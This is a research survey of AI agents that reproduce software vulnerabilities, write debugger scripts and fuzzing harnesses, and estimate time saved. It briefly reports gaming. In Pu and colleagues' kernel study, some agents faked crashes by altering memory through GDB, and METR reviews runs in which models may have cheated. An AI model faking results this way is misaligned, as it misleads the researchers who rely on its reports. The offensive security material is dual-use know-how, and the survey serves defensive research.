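The vulnerabilities involved 29 programming languages. CVE-Genie had at least one success in 22 of them and none in the other seven.

Only about 3% of the vulnerabilities were memory errors, so the 51% mostly reflects web applications and libraries rather than the C and C++ programs that many bug hunters study. CVE-Genie reproduced 8 of 13 heap buffer overflows but only 3 of 10 use-after-free bugs, in which a program uses memory it has already released. None of the 10 use-after-free bugs came with a proof of concept. In some cases, the agents had built the target without a sanitizer, and the memory error gave no visible sign.

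#### Where attempts failed

In a smaller trial of 60 vulnerabilities, the best setup model built the right environment for 32. CVE-Genie then produced valid exploits for 16 of those 32 and correct checking programs for 15. Across repeated runs of the whole process, the results varied mainly because of setup. This supports Guillaume's view that the environment is often what stops an agent, although half of the correct environments still didn't lead to a valid exploit.

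The critics seem to matter a lot. Ullah and colleagues took 15 vulnerabilities that the full system had reproduced every time and removed one part of the system at a time. Without critics, it reproduced eight, and false reproductions rose by 47%. A single agent using OpenAI's o3 model and the same tools reproduced none. This comparison favors the full system because the researchers chose only vulnerabilities it had already reproduced. o3 is also an old model, and Carlini's work with simple scripts suggests that newer ones need less structure around them, though their results would still need a separate check.

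### Web applications with several parts

In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (October 2025), Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents could reproduce flaws in web software. They first tried 20 agents on three CVEs and compared the agents on 16 points, such as whether they could run scripts and recover from errors. They then tested OpenHands, SWE-agent and CAI on 80 CVEs, running each agent with three models. The best combination, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, reproduced 22.5% of the vulnerabilities within three attempts.

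This combination did best on prototype pollution, reproducing five of eight cases. Prototype pollution lets an attacker change properties shared by all objects in a JavaScript program. These flaws were in libraries, so the agent usually had to install only the library and its dependencies. The agent also reproduced three of five cases of cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send an unwanted request.

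It did much worse on applications that needed a database, a separate front end and other services running together. It reproduced 16% of cross-site scripting flaws, where an attacker gets a website to run their code in a visitor's browser. It reproduced none of the 12 SQL injection flaws, where an attacker's input becomes part of a database command.

Liu and colleagues also tested the stages separately. For the proof-of-concept stage, they gave the agents the exact location of the flaw, and people checked the results. With the best combination, 70% of the scripts ran without an error but only 21.3% triggered the vulnerability, so an agent that treats a normal exit as success would usually be wrong.

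Login was a major obstacle. In a separate experiment on 12 SQL injection flaws, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 triggered 67% of the flaws when given a login token, 50% when told to log in by itself, and 8% when given no login information. The same combination had triggered no SQL injection flaws in the main test, so its failure there probably had more to do with reaching the vulnerable page than with understanding the bug.

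Liu and colleagues say that having to log in reduced success by 33.3% on average, but their table shows a larger drop. Across all nine combinations of agent and model, average success fell from 50% with a token to about 28% without one, a relative drop of 44%.

These agents had no browser, which makes many login procedures much harder. They also used models that are now well over a year old, so today's agents would probably score far above 22.5%. But the study excluded projects larger than 30 megabytes, and big web applications may be harder to set up than the ones it tested.

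### Better plans and weak checks

An agent whose exploit fails may keep correcting the code when the whole approach is wrong, or abandon a good approach because of a small coding error. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) presents Cve2PoC, a system that tries to distinguish these problems. After each failure, a language model scores the code and the plan of attack separately. If the plan looks sound, the system stays in an inner loop and repairs or rewrites the code. If the plan scores badly, or repeated repairs don't help, an outer loop makes a new plan.

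Liu and colleagues describe five attempts by Cve2PoC to exploit a prototype pollution flaw in set-in, a small JavaScript package. The first attempt reached the vulnerable code but had no effect, so the system adjusted the input. The second failed because the package was missing, so the system rewrote the script. The third and fourth made no progress. The system then switched to a JavaScript environment that was already set up, and the exploit worked. Much of the trouble came from the environment, although the example is meant to show the value of changing plans.

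Cve2PoC reproduced 82.9% of 387 vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages and 54.3% of 230 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python. CAI, the best of the other agents compared, reached 71.6% and 33.9% with the same model. Without its planning stage, Cve2PoC reproduced 53.7% of the vulnerabilities in the JavaScript packages. Both collections make setup fairly easy, because the first gives the exact package and version and the second comes with ready-made containers. These results therefore aren't directly comparable with CVE-Genie's 51%.

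The way Liu and colleagues measured success is a bigger concern. By their definition, a proof of concept must fail on the patched version, but the checker they describe in detail doesn't test this. It checks whether the script finished normally, searches the output for signs of success, and passes unclear cases to a language model. One of those signs is a message that Cve2PoC writes into the script, so a faulty script could print it without triggering the vulnerability.

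The success rates come from this same checker. Zhou and colleagues found that several setup tools looked much better by their own criteria than in a separate review, so these rates could also be too high. Three security professionals rated 100 of Cve2PoC's scripts for readability, reusability and professionalism, but not for whether they triggered the right vulnerability. Running each script on the patched version would be a simple way to find out how many successes are real.

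### CyberGym and triggering without setup

CyberGym runs every input on both the vulnerable and the patched version. It covers 1,507 memory bugs in 188 open-source C and C++ projects, and 1,368 of them come from ARVO.

ARVO, an earlier system, rebuilds old vulnerable versions by following fixed rules instead of using an agent. It can do this because OSS-Fuzz already provides the hardest parts for each bug, which are a build setup for the project and an input that causes the crash. ARVO uses these to create a container in which researchers can rebuild the vulnerable code and reproduce the crash. This works well for projects that OSS-Fuzz covers, but ARVO can't start from a written report about some other program, and it is limited to the kinds of bugs that fuzzing and sanitizers detect.

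To find the patched version, Wang and colleagues do a binary search through the changes developers made on the day the crash stopped occurring, which identifies the exact change that fixed the bug. They then compile the code from before and after that change with sanitizers.

In the main version of the test, an agent receives a short description of the bug, the vulnerable source code and a compiled program. It can submit inputs to the program as often as its budget allows, and it sees the output each time. It succeeds if an input causes a sanitizer error in the vulnerable version but not in the patched one. This is stricter than the checks in CVE-Genie or Cve2PoC. However, the type and location of the error don't have to match the description, so an input could pass by triggering a second bug that the same patch fixes. The researchers tried to prevent this by leaving out patches that described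 more than one fix.

GPT-4.1 reproduced more of the bugs when the reports were more detailed. It reproduced 9.4% from a description alone, 13.1% when the report also included the function calls leading to the crash, and 17.1% when it included the patch as well.

CyberGym scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark came out in June 2025, the best agents reproduced about 20% of the bugs. According to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, Anthropic's Mythos model reached 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies have now reported scores above 90%. Open models have improved too. *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始*, a November 2026 article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported that both closed and open models often exceed 80% on security benchmarks that include CyberGym.

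Small differences between the top CyberGym scores mean little. depthfirst found that some of the remaining failures came from the test itself, such as a description that didn't match the patch. In others, the agent had triggered a different bug. The company is developing its own evaluations, so it has some interest in persuading customers to stop relying on CyberGym, but the problems it describes are plausible for any large collection of old bugs.

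CyberGym measures how well agents trigger bugs in targets that are already set up. The agent doesn't have to find the right version, install old libraries, make a sanitizer work or write a harness. A score above 90% therefore suggests that a researcher with a finished build can leave most of the remaining work on a known memory bug to an agent. It doesn't show whether an agent can produce that build when the researcher has only a CVE number.

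The gap between CyberGym's 90% and CVE-Genie's 51% cannot be attributed to setup alone, because CVE-Genie also used much older models and mostly tested web applications and libraries. A fair comparison would test the same current model on the same bugs, once with a build and once without.

OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, introduces a model for finding and validating vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities, almost five times as many as Mu and colleagues attempted by hand. This count doesn't show what share of attempts succeeded or how much of the setup people had done beforehand.

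### Checking reports that may be false

Maintainers and security teams could use agents to check the bug reports they receive, and Guillaume's tool does this for web applications. A new report is often harder to check than an old CVE because there may be no patch. Without one, the recipient can't compare the target with a fixed version, and the agent lacks one of its best clues. When Ullah and colleagues withheld the patches from CVE-Genie, it reproduced ten of the 15 vulnerabilities it had previously reproduced every time. With only the short CVE descriptions, it reproduced nine.

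A maintainer can partly make up for this by writing a trial fix and rerunning the test. If the program still fails, either the fix or the reported cause is wrong.

New reports may also describe bugs that don't exist. Suppose a project receives 100 reports, only ten of them real, and an agent reproduces half of the real ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the others. It will confirm about five real bugs and four or five false ones, so nearly half of its confirmations will be wrong. These rates are invented, but CVE-Genie's perfect audit doesn't rule out a similar error rate on new reports. All of CVE-Genie's successes came from published CVEs, nearly all of which were presumably real, so the audit couldn't show how the system would handle mostly false reports.

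A failed reproduction doesn't show that a report is false. CVE-Genie failed to reproduce almost half of the published vulnerabilities it was tested on, sometimes because it rejected an exploit that worked. A maintainer who closed every report that an agent couldn't reproduce would dismiss many real bugs.

Someone who reports a crash can save the recipient work by including a test that reproduces it. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber produced reproducible tests for 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity. Mozilla's engineers already have working builds of Firefox, so they can run such a test without setting up the target. They should run it on their own clean copy of the target, as Cloudflare does.

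### A blind test with false reports

Researchers could measure reliability by giving agents a mix of true and false reports without revealing how many are false. depthfirst also wants evaluations to measure false positives. The true reports should include private ones that have never appeared online, so a model can't rely on an exploit from its training data.

Testers can easily make some false reports by pairing a true description with a fixed version of the software, or by changing the description so that it places the bug in a function that handles its input safely. They should also include convincing reports written by language models, like the vulnerabilities ChatGPT invented in Jericho's test. Experts would have to examine these carefully, because an invented report could describe a real bug by accident.

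Agents would choose from three answers: reproduced, not reproduced, and unable to set up the target. Without the last option, testers couldn't tell whether "not reproduced" meant that the agent had found reason to doubt the report or that it had failed to install a database. Half the agents would receive a finished build and the other half only the report, to measure how much setup reduces the success rate.

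A hidden script would run every proof of concept on clean copies of both versions and apply the strict test to memory bugs. For other bugs, the testers would check for a specific effect, such as a deleted record, and confirm that the exploit caused it through the reported flaw. People would then examine a random sample of both confirmed and rejected reports.

The test would need a fairly large number of false reports. If an agent wrongly confirmed none of 50, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the agent would have to judge about 300 without a mistake. At CVE-Genie's average cost, 300 reports would cost less than $1,000 to run, so most of the expense would be the experts' time.

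If agents almost never confirmed a false report, maintainers could start fixing confirmed bugs immediately and spend their own time on the reports that agents couldn't reproduce. If agents often confirmed false reports, somebody would have to check every confirmation by hand, which would take up much of the time saved on setup.

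## Debugger scripts, test harnesses and whether code must be run at all

Once a target builds and crashes on demand, a researcher still has to work out why it crashes, and may want to look for unreported bugs. Agents can write the tools for both jobs, and being able to run the target seems to help them a lot. An interactive debugger helps with some bugs but makes almost no difference with others. Many of the harnesses that models write cause crashes that couldn't happen in a real program.

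### Tools that record what a program does

A debugger script makes a debugger, such as GDB on Linux, pause the target at a chosen place (a breakpoint), print some values and let the program continue. A script can repeat this thousands of times, which would be tedious by hand.

An agent can also replace a library function with its own version. On Linux, the `LD_PRELOAD` environment variable makes a program load the agent's version before the usual one. The replacement logs its arguments and then calls the original, so the program otherwise behaves as before. This requires no debugger and no change to the target's source, but it doesn't work on functions compiled into the program.

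A trace is a record of what a program does as it runs, such as every request it makes to the operating system. An agent can compare the trace of a run that fails with the trace of one that doesn't to find where they first differ. Coverage measurement records which lines of code ran. If a fuzzer finds nothing in a day and the coverage shows that it never got past a file's checksum check, the code after that check is still untested.

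### Logging the size requested and the size copied

*The vulnerability detection agent* (Yan, 2026), a tutorial from Anthropic, provides a 45-line C program with three planted memory bugs. One function, `parse_alpha`, allocates 32 bytes of memory and then copies `len` bytes from a file into it, where `len` depends on the length of the file. An agent reading this code would suspect an overflow.

To test the suspicion, the agent writes a debugger script with two breakpoints. The first pauses when `parse_alpha` requests memory and prints the number of bytes requested. The second pauses just before the copy and prints `len`. The program sends a file to `parse_alpha` if its first byte is the letter A, so the agent makes three files that start with A and runs the script on each:

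| Bytes after the A | Requested | Copied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32 | 20 | Fits |
| 32 | 32 | 32 | Fits exactly |
| 36 | 32 | 36 | Writes 4 bytes too many |

The third file confirms the overflow, even if the program exits normally. AddressSanitizer would report the error anyway, but the log adds the two numbers, which show that the program took the length from the file without checking it against the buffer size.

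If the program had a check that rejected any file with more than 32 bytes after the A, the script would print nothing for the third file, because the program would never reach `parse_alpha`. That would refute the suspicion for that file, but to refute it for every file, the agent would also have to read the check and make sure that no other code calls `parse_alpha`. The first two files alone couldn't have refuted the suspicion, because they would have fitted with or without the check.

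The script would miss the other two bugs. `parse_charlie` requests 64 bytes and never copies more than 64, but with certain files it releases the memory before copying into it. To catch this, the script would also have to log when memory is released. `parse_bravo` copies into a fixed array and never requests memory, so the script would log only one of the two numbers. An agent therefore needs some idea of what is wrong before it can decide what to log.

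### One batch or an open session

An agent can run this script in one batch by starting the debugger with a list of commands and reading the output after the program ends. Every run starts from the same state, and a person can save the script and rerun it. But the agent has to choose in advance what to print. If it then needs different output, it has to edit the script and start again, which is slow when the target takes ten minutes to reach the failure.

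The alternative is to keep the debugger open and let the agent choose each command after seeing the last result. Agents often do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to other software. A server program holds the debugging session and lets the model call operations such as setting a breakpoint or reading memory. The agent can then follow a suspicious pointer to see what it points to.

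A debugger session that stays open can fail in ways that a batch of commands can't. Early in the development of *InspectCoder* (2025), a system for repairing code, the model controlled a debugger directly. It corrupted the session by issuing commands that weren't valid at that moment, such as setting a breakpoint after the program had crashed. The debugger's long output also confused it. Adding a layer of software between the model and the debugger fixed both problems. The developers also tried having a model predict the debugger's output, but its predictions were unreliable.

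An agent can also let the program run past the point it wanted to examine. To prevent this, memoryforensics1's MCP server for WinDbg, Microsoft's debugger, blocks the ordinary commands for running and stepping, so the model has to use separate operations that always return control to it.

A crash in an operating system kernel can take down the agent's tools along with the target. Netskope's *Teaching OpenAI 5.5 to Hunt Memory Corruption Bugs* (2026) describes how the security company avoided this when testing its own Windows products. The target ran in one virtual machine and the WinDbg debugger in another, while the agent ran on the physical computer. If the target stopped responding, the agent treated the timeout as a possible crash and collected evidence through the debugger before restarting the machine.

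### Where a debugger makes a difference

Removing the debugger barely affected agents' success in one large experiment, even though pausing a program to look inside it is a basic part of human debugging. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents the patches for 100 exploitable Linux kernel bugs and had them trigger each bug in a virtual machine. The agents often used the debugger GDB. The stronger of the two models set breakpoints for 62 bugs and inspected variables about five times per bug, although the agents almost never stepped through code line by line. When the researchers removed GDB, the stronger model's success rate fell from 56% to 55%, and the other model's stayed at 47%.

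Pu and colleagues examined ten successful runs by hand and found that GDB had mostly confirmed the agent's existing hypotheses and rarely led to a real correction. But the experiment could have missed an effect of several percentage points. When they repeated the original test with GDB, the stronger model scored 52%, and 18 bugs had a different outcome from the first time.

Debuggers helped more in *DebugHarness* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026). An agent received 200 known C and C++ bugs, each with an input that triggered it, and had to write a patch for each. A patch counted as a fix if it stopped the crash without breaking the project's tests. The agent fixed 77% of the bugs with no debugger, 82% with GDB alone, and 89.5% with GDB and two other tools. One inspects the heap, the area from which programs request memory. The other, rr, records a run and can play it backward.

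The difference probably comes from what each agent already knew. A patch shows roughly where the mistake is, so the kernel agents mainly had to work out how to reach it. The DebugHarness agent knew only where the program crashed. In one bug in the programming language mruby, the program crashes when it calls a method that no longer exists. The mistake is in another file, where removing a method fails to clear an old entry from a cache. The function responsible has finished by the time of the crash, so it doesn't appear in the sanitizer report. With rr, an agent can trace the bad pointer back to where it came from.

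Results by type of bug fit this explanation. Without the debugging tools, success on use-after-free bugs fell from 86.7% to 70.6%, and on null pointer errors from 90.8% to 70.8%. Success on stack overflows, where the crash is usually close to the mistake, changed much less. But Sun and colleagues ran this comparison only with DeepSeek-V3.2. GLM-5, a stronger model, fixed 94.5% of the bugs with all the tools, and removing the debugging tools might affect it less.

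A debugger can also mislead an agent. With a debugger, the agent failed to fix five bugs that it fixed without one, mostly because heavy compiler optimization made the debugger show wrong values or none. Rebuilding with less optimization helps, unless the bug occurs only in the optimized program.

This evidence doesn't show that agents can succeed without running the target. The kernel agents could always run their attempts and read the crash messages, even without GDB. In the main test, the stronger model had to compile and upload more than one version of its program in 50 of its 56 successes.

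An agent can sometimes build a substitute when no debugger is available. *Feeding Claude Phrack Articles for Fun and Profit* (Ryan A. and Duong, 2026) describes a job at Calif in which Claude adapted an existing test for a known flaw in rsync, a file-copying program, to a different type of processor. The container had no GDB, no system call tracer and no administrator access.

Claude found five faults in the adapted test anyway. It replaced the library function that compares two blocks of memory and logged what one block contained, which showed that a value had moved to a different position on the new processor. It wrote a 200-line program that caught the target's crashes and saved its registers and memory. This program used the same operating system feature as GDB and could set breakpoints, so Claude had in effect written a small debugger. Claude also recorded the real rsync client's network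 traffic and compared it, byte by byte, with what its own code sent. This is one case that the firm chose to publish, and rsync's source code was available throughout.

### Harnesses for zlib

Logging and debugging are most useful when an agent already has a failure or suspected bug to investigate. To look for unknown bugs, it can write fuzzing harnesses. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) reports on a project that the security firm runs with OpenAI. The firm's engineers asked the model to find a particular class of bugs in the compression library zlib but didn't tell it how.

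The model decided against spending tokens on reading zlib's source, since so many people had already reviewed it. It built zlib with AddressSanitizer and a sanitizer for undefined behavior (operations whose result the C language doesn't define). It used zlib's existing edge-case tests as a guide for the fuzzer's starting files and wrote harnesses for about a dozen entry points. It also compiled zlib with different options to reach code that the standard build leaves out.

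OSS-Fuzz already tests zlib, but its harness passes random data to the functions that read and write compressed files. The model's most successful harness imitated backpressure, which occurs when the operating system temporarily stops accepting data because the receiver can't keep up. This put zlib into valid states that random data couldn't produce, and the harness found bugs in those states.

One of the first crashes, in a function named `inflateBack`, happened when the calling program failed to supply another function that `inflateBack` needed. A normal program would be extremely unlikely to make that mistake, so the model recorded the crash as unreachable. Trail of Bits attributes this decision partly to strict rules in the goal about what counted as a reportable bug.

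The zlib work is good evidence that a model can choose and build a set of instruments without step-by-step instructions. The quality of those instruments is harder to judge because, as of July 2026, Trail of Bits hadn't published the harnesses or the bugs, which were still awaiting fixes, and its partner in the project sells the model. The report also doesn't include a run where the same model only read the code, so it's unclear whether dismissing reading was right.

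### Crashes that the harness causes

Models often make mistakes like the one with `inflateBack` when they write harnesses. A harness that skips a required setup function, like the libpng harness that allocated too little memory, can produce a convincing sanitizer report. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) presents a system whose harnesses found 15 real bugs but caused 43 false crashes, mainly by calling internal functions too early or with invalid arguments.

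*FuzzAgent* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 94% to nearly 100% for three earlier harness generators. Its own agents, which compare each crash with the library's documentation, reduced the rate to about 20%. The developers examined 20 of the remaining errors. In 12, the agent hadn't found the library's rules, and in the other eight it had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. A newer model, GLM-5.2, classified 14 of the same 20 cases correctly, so some of these errors should disappear as models improve.

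*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes QuartetFuzz, a system that checks the harness before fuzzing starts. The harness must have no bugs of its own, follow the library's rules, use public functions instead of internal ones that skip safety checks, and reach code where a memory error is possible. An agent reads its own harness, guesses where it might break these requirements, and writes inputs to expose the mistake. It runs some of them in GDB with a breakpoint on the target function to check that the harness reaches it.

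These checks stopped 58 crashes that the harnesses had caused. QuartetFuzz then sent 42 bug reports to 23 projects. Developers confirmed or fixed 29 and rejected two, which Sheng and colleagues count as a false-positive rate of 4.8%. The other 11 had no verdict yet, so the final rate could be higher.

People make these mistakes too. Sheng and colleagues also used QuartetFuzz to examine 586 harnesses already in use on OSS-Fuzz and found 53 problems, 45 of which the projects' maintainers confirmed. Repairing some of the faulty harnesses exposed two bugs they had hidden, including a faulty read in the encryption library OpenSSL that was more than 25 years old. A harness that misses bugs can therefore be as misleading as one that raises false alarms, and people are less likely to notice it.

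An added check can be wrong even when the harness calls the library correctly. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rule added to a harness for a YAML parsing library. The rule caused 141 crashes, but the researchers judged the failure a false positive because the rule didn't hold for some valid multi-line text. They explained the problem to ChatGPT, which revised the harness, but three more hours of fuzzing produced 162 crashes, all from the same rule.

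### When measuring changes the target

Some instruments change the behavior they are meant to record. Suppose one thread (a part of a program that runs alongside others) releases a block of memory just before another thread reads it, and the program crashes. If the first thread writes a log line before releasing the memory, the delay may let the second finish reading in time, and the crash disappears. A breakpoint causes a much longer delay. The rr tool runs only one thread at a time, so some of these bugs, known as race conditions, may never occur in its recordings. An agent that sees no crash while logging shouldn't conclude that it has found the cause or that the bug is gone.

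The kernel agents triggered race conditions much less often than other bugs. With the stronger model, they triggered 29% of race conditions and 64% of other bugs. GDB rarely helped with race conditions, because the difficulty was getting two events to happen at almost the same moment.

Adding print statements to the source moves code and data to different addresses. Claude did this in an earlier session of Calif's rsync work, and a person had to point out that the addresses it was relying on no longer matched the original program. A replacement library function or a debugger would have left the program file unchanged.

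Debuggers let an agent change values as well as read them, as FirmCure does to get past a failed hardware check. In four of Pu and colleagues' runs, agents produced fake crashes by using GDB to alter the kernel's memory or call its functions directly. The researchers counted these runs as failures. The final proof of concept should always run without the debugger attached.

### What reading can settle

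The problems with harnesses make reading the source look attractive instead, and an agent can do that even when nobody has managed to build the program. Some bugs are clear from the source alone. If a web page deletes a record without checking who is logged in, and nothing else in the application performs that check, running the code adds little. The overflow in `parse_alpha` is almost as clear, because the whole program fits on a page.

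Reading code can also cover more of a large program. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, describes tests on an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a web application for managing network addresses. An autonomous testing agent ran for almost 12 hours without finding it, and leading models found it only some of the time. A model running on the researcher's own computer found it every time when a simple program made it review the code file by file. Almost every model recognized the flaw once it reached the right file, so the main difficulty was reaching that file.

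As with the FFmpeg bug, a model can find an input that fuzzers rarely produce. VentureBeat describes a bug that Claude found in CGIF, a library for GIF images. CGIF relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original, which is nearly always true. Claude used its knowledge of the compression method to work out how this could fail. A fuzzer can run every line of that code without generating the data that triggers the bug.

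Reading code is less reliable when a bug depends on something outside the source. In Yan's tutorial, the model read the small program and listed all three planted bugs, but it also noted that it couldn't determine from the code which compiler protections the finished program would have or whether another program checked the files first. Netskope had this problem on a larger scale. Some of the code the model considered dangerous was unreachable in the installed product, which used an older message format than the source suggested, had retired some commands, and lacked some expected device interfaces. The agent learned to send small, harmless messages first to find out what the product would accept.

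### False reports and the case for running the code

When nobody runs the code, errors like these end up in bug reports. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) tested coding agents on 11 Python web applications. Claude Code, using Sonnet 4, found 46 real vulnerabilities, but 86% of its reports were false. Current models are much better, so that figure is mainly of historical interest.

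A second model can filter reports without running any code. Carlini's loop does this with another run of the same model, while Cloudflare recommends a different model, which is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. This check is not always enough. PentesterLab describes a bug-hunting bot for web applications whose raw findings were about 80% false. After its developers added an agent solely to disprove them, about 60% were still false. The bot could test live websites, so access to a running target doesn't guarantee good reports either, and somebody still has to define what result would prove the bug.

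Niels Provos, in an article for APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, argues for a strict division of labor: "Hypothesize statically, validate by execution." He thinks static analysis, which examines code without running it, inevitably produces many false reports, and that a working proof of concept is the quickest way to remove them.

Provos tested this on a flaw in how the OpenBSD operating system handles network connections. He had introduced the flaw in 1998, and Anthropic's Mythos model had recently found it. In the first run, the agent couldn't start OpenBSD inside its container, so it only read the code. It identified the bug but produced no proof of concept. Provos then guided a model toward testing the affected function in isolation. The model wrote a small fuzzer that tried the possible inputs in seconds and found that the failure occurred only in a window of two sequence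 numbers out of about 4.3 billion. The model then used those values to crash a complete OpenBSD system in a virtual machine.

His workflow now uses three levels of testing. The agent starts with a single function, moves to a harness that combines several parts of the program, and runs the complete system only if it needs to. This lets it reject bad ideas before anyone builds the whole target. A crash at the first level needs confirmation at a higher one, as with a camera's parser compiled for a desktop computer. The higher levels can also give wrong results. In a later case involving a media program, the full test environment had so little memory that the bug didn't appear at first.

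The OpenBSD case supports running code to find the exact trigger and prove the bug. But the first report had no proof of concept and the bug was real, so the case doesn't support Provos's description of unproven reports as noise. If researchers rejected every unproven report, they would throw away correct findings about any device or program they couldn't run.

Anthropic's *Defending Code Reference Harness* (2026), example code for security teams, includes analysis both with and without running the target. On the first day, a team has Claude read the source without building anything, and the instructions warn of more false positives. On the second day, the team runs an automated pipeline for memory bugs. The pipeline compiles the target with AddressSanitizer in a container, and an agent divides the program into areas so that the bug-hunting agents don't all find the same flaw. Each bug-hunting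 agent reads the code and tries malformed inputs until one crashes the program three times out of three. A separate agent then reproduces the crash in a new container, using only the proof of concept from the first agent.

The fresh container serves the same purpose as the clean copies that Cloudflare and Carlini use. Requiring three crashes out of three makes the result easy to repeat, but it would reject a race condition that appears once in ten runs. A team must also supply build instructions for each target before it can use the pipeline.

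Running the code can't settle whether a bug matters. traeai's *使用大语言模型保障源代码安全*, a repost of Anthropic's guide to securing source code, mentions a team whose reports had a 40% false-positive rate even though the bugs were reproducible. The developers had dismissed the false positives because the attacks didn't fit the project's threat model, its account of who might attack and how. Written guidance may reduce such false positives more than another test would. In Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers say that the security documentation of PyCA, a group of Python cryptography projects, greatly reduced false positives.

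### Measuring what execution adds

ZenML's *AI-Powered Vulnerability Discovery and Patching at Scale* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's work with security teams, says that up to 90% of the findings were real. The teams had also used threat models and separate reviews, so the figure doesn't show how much running the code contributed. Published successes don't show this either. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* says that readers can't tell whether the examples published for Anthropic's Mythos model are typical without knowing the false alarm rate of its unfiltered output.

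A direct comparison would give the same model the same programs under four conditions. In the first, it could only read the source. In the second, another model would review its reports, also only by reading the source. In the third, it would receive a finished sanitizer build and could run inputs and write harnesses. In the fourth, it would also have a debugger, tracing tools and coverage measurement. Every condition would have the same total budget, including any review, because otherwise the agents with more tools might do better just by working longer.

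The programs should contain recently found, unpublished bugs, including race conditions and missing permission checks as well as memory errors. Some should be versions in which experts have fixed every bug they know of. Testers would run each condition several times, since Pu and colleagues saw many outcomes change between identical runs. Testers would also keep every report the agents wrote, including those that a later check rejected.

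Experts would decide whether each reported bug was real without knowing which condition the report came from. They would have to test the bug in the complete program, not in the agent's harness. They couldn't reject a report only because it lacked a proof of concept, since that would guarantee that the agents that could run code scored better.

The testers should count missed bugs separately from false reports, because they affect setup differently. If agents that only read code find the same bugs as agents that run it but make more false reports, a researcher can start reading immediately and build the target only when there is a report to check. If agents that run code find bugs the others miss, the researcher has to build the target first, and a program that nobody can build cannot be fully examined, however well models read code.

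## How much calendar time is saved

Agents can probably take over most of the hours a researcher spends on setup, but nobody has measured this in a controlled trial. Total project time will usually fall by a smaller share than setup time, and sometimes the project won't finish any earlier. Published figures are hard to compare because they mix up four quantities: the researcher's hours, the agent's running time, calendar time and money.

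### Hours, running time, dates and money

The researcher's hours are all the time a person spends on the job, including writing instructions, reading the agent's output and checking the result. Running time is how long the agent works, whether or not anyone is watching. Calendar time runs from the start of the project to its end, including nights and waiting. Money covers salaries, model fees and rented computers.

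Calendar time and working time can move in opposite directions. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, engineers set up Python projects in about 14 minutes, while the RAT agent took 31. Someone who needed the project immediately would have waited longer with the agent, but an engineer with other work to do would have saved most of the 14 minutes. Model fees are usually the smallest part of the cost. CVE-Genie's successes cost an average of $2.77 each, so if a researcher's time costs $100 an hour, half an hour of checking costs about 18 times as much as the run.

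An agent can also finish its work long before the people around it finish theirs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reports that METR launches about 1,000 runs to evaluate a model. The runs should take roughly a day, but the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks because the software that manages the runs breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated.

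Faster setup makes a project finish sooner only if setup was holding it up. Suppose a colleague spends eight days building the target while the researcher spends the same eight days reading its source code, and the researcher doesn't need a running copy until the reading is finished. An agent that does the build in one day saves the colleague about a week of work, but the project ends on the same date. A faster build also wouldn't change the end date if everyone were waiting for a device to arrive in the mail.

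### An illustrative 20-day project

Now suppose that setup does hold up the project, because one researcher does all the work and can't start looking for bugs until the target runs. The project takes 20 working days, eight for setup and 12 for finding bugs and writing them up. If an agent takes over the setup but the researcher still spends one day steering it and one day checking its work, setup falls from eight days to two, or by 75%, and the whole project falls from 20 days to 14, or by 30%.

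These numbers are illustrative, but the same calculation works for any project of this kind. The saving for the whole project (30%) is setup's share of the project (40%) multiplied by the share of setup that the agent removes (75%). Even an agent that did the setup instantly and perfectly would leave 12 days of work, so no setup tool could save more than 40%. If setup had taken only two of the 20 days, an agent that removed 75% of it would shorten the project by 7.5%. There is no good estimate of setup's share in real projects. The 9.8 hours per vulnerability that Mu and colleagues measured, for example, don't include the search for new bugs.

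The 14-day total also depends on the agent working overnight or while the researcher is steering it. If the agent needs three more working days and the researcher has nothing else to do on the project during that time, the project takes 17 days, although the researcher's own work still adds up to 14.

Preparing several targets in parallel removes most of that waiting. Suppose the researcher wants five such targets ready before starting on any of them. By hand, that takes 40 days. With an agent working on one target at a time, each takes five days (one of steering, three of waiting and one of checking), for a total of 25. If agents work on all five at once, the researcher can steer or check one target while the others run, and the total falls to a little over ten days. Adding more agents won't reduce it below ten, because the researcher still has to spend five days steering and five checking.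 A script that checks versions and sanitizer settings on all five targets could reduce the total further.

The agent's mistakes can waste more time than the agent saves, depending on when the researcher notices them. Suppose the agent has linked the single target to a newer library, which no longer contains the code the researcher wants to study. If the researcher notices only at the end, it takes two days to get a correct copy and another 12 to repeat the work.

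| What happens | Working days | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A person does the setup | 20 | |
| The agent produces a correct copy | 14 | −30% |
| The agent gives up after a day of steering, and a person does the setup | 21 | +5% |
| The copy is wrong, and the researcher notices halfway through the search for bugs | 22 | +10% |
| The copy is wrong, and the researcher notices at the end | 28 | +40% |

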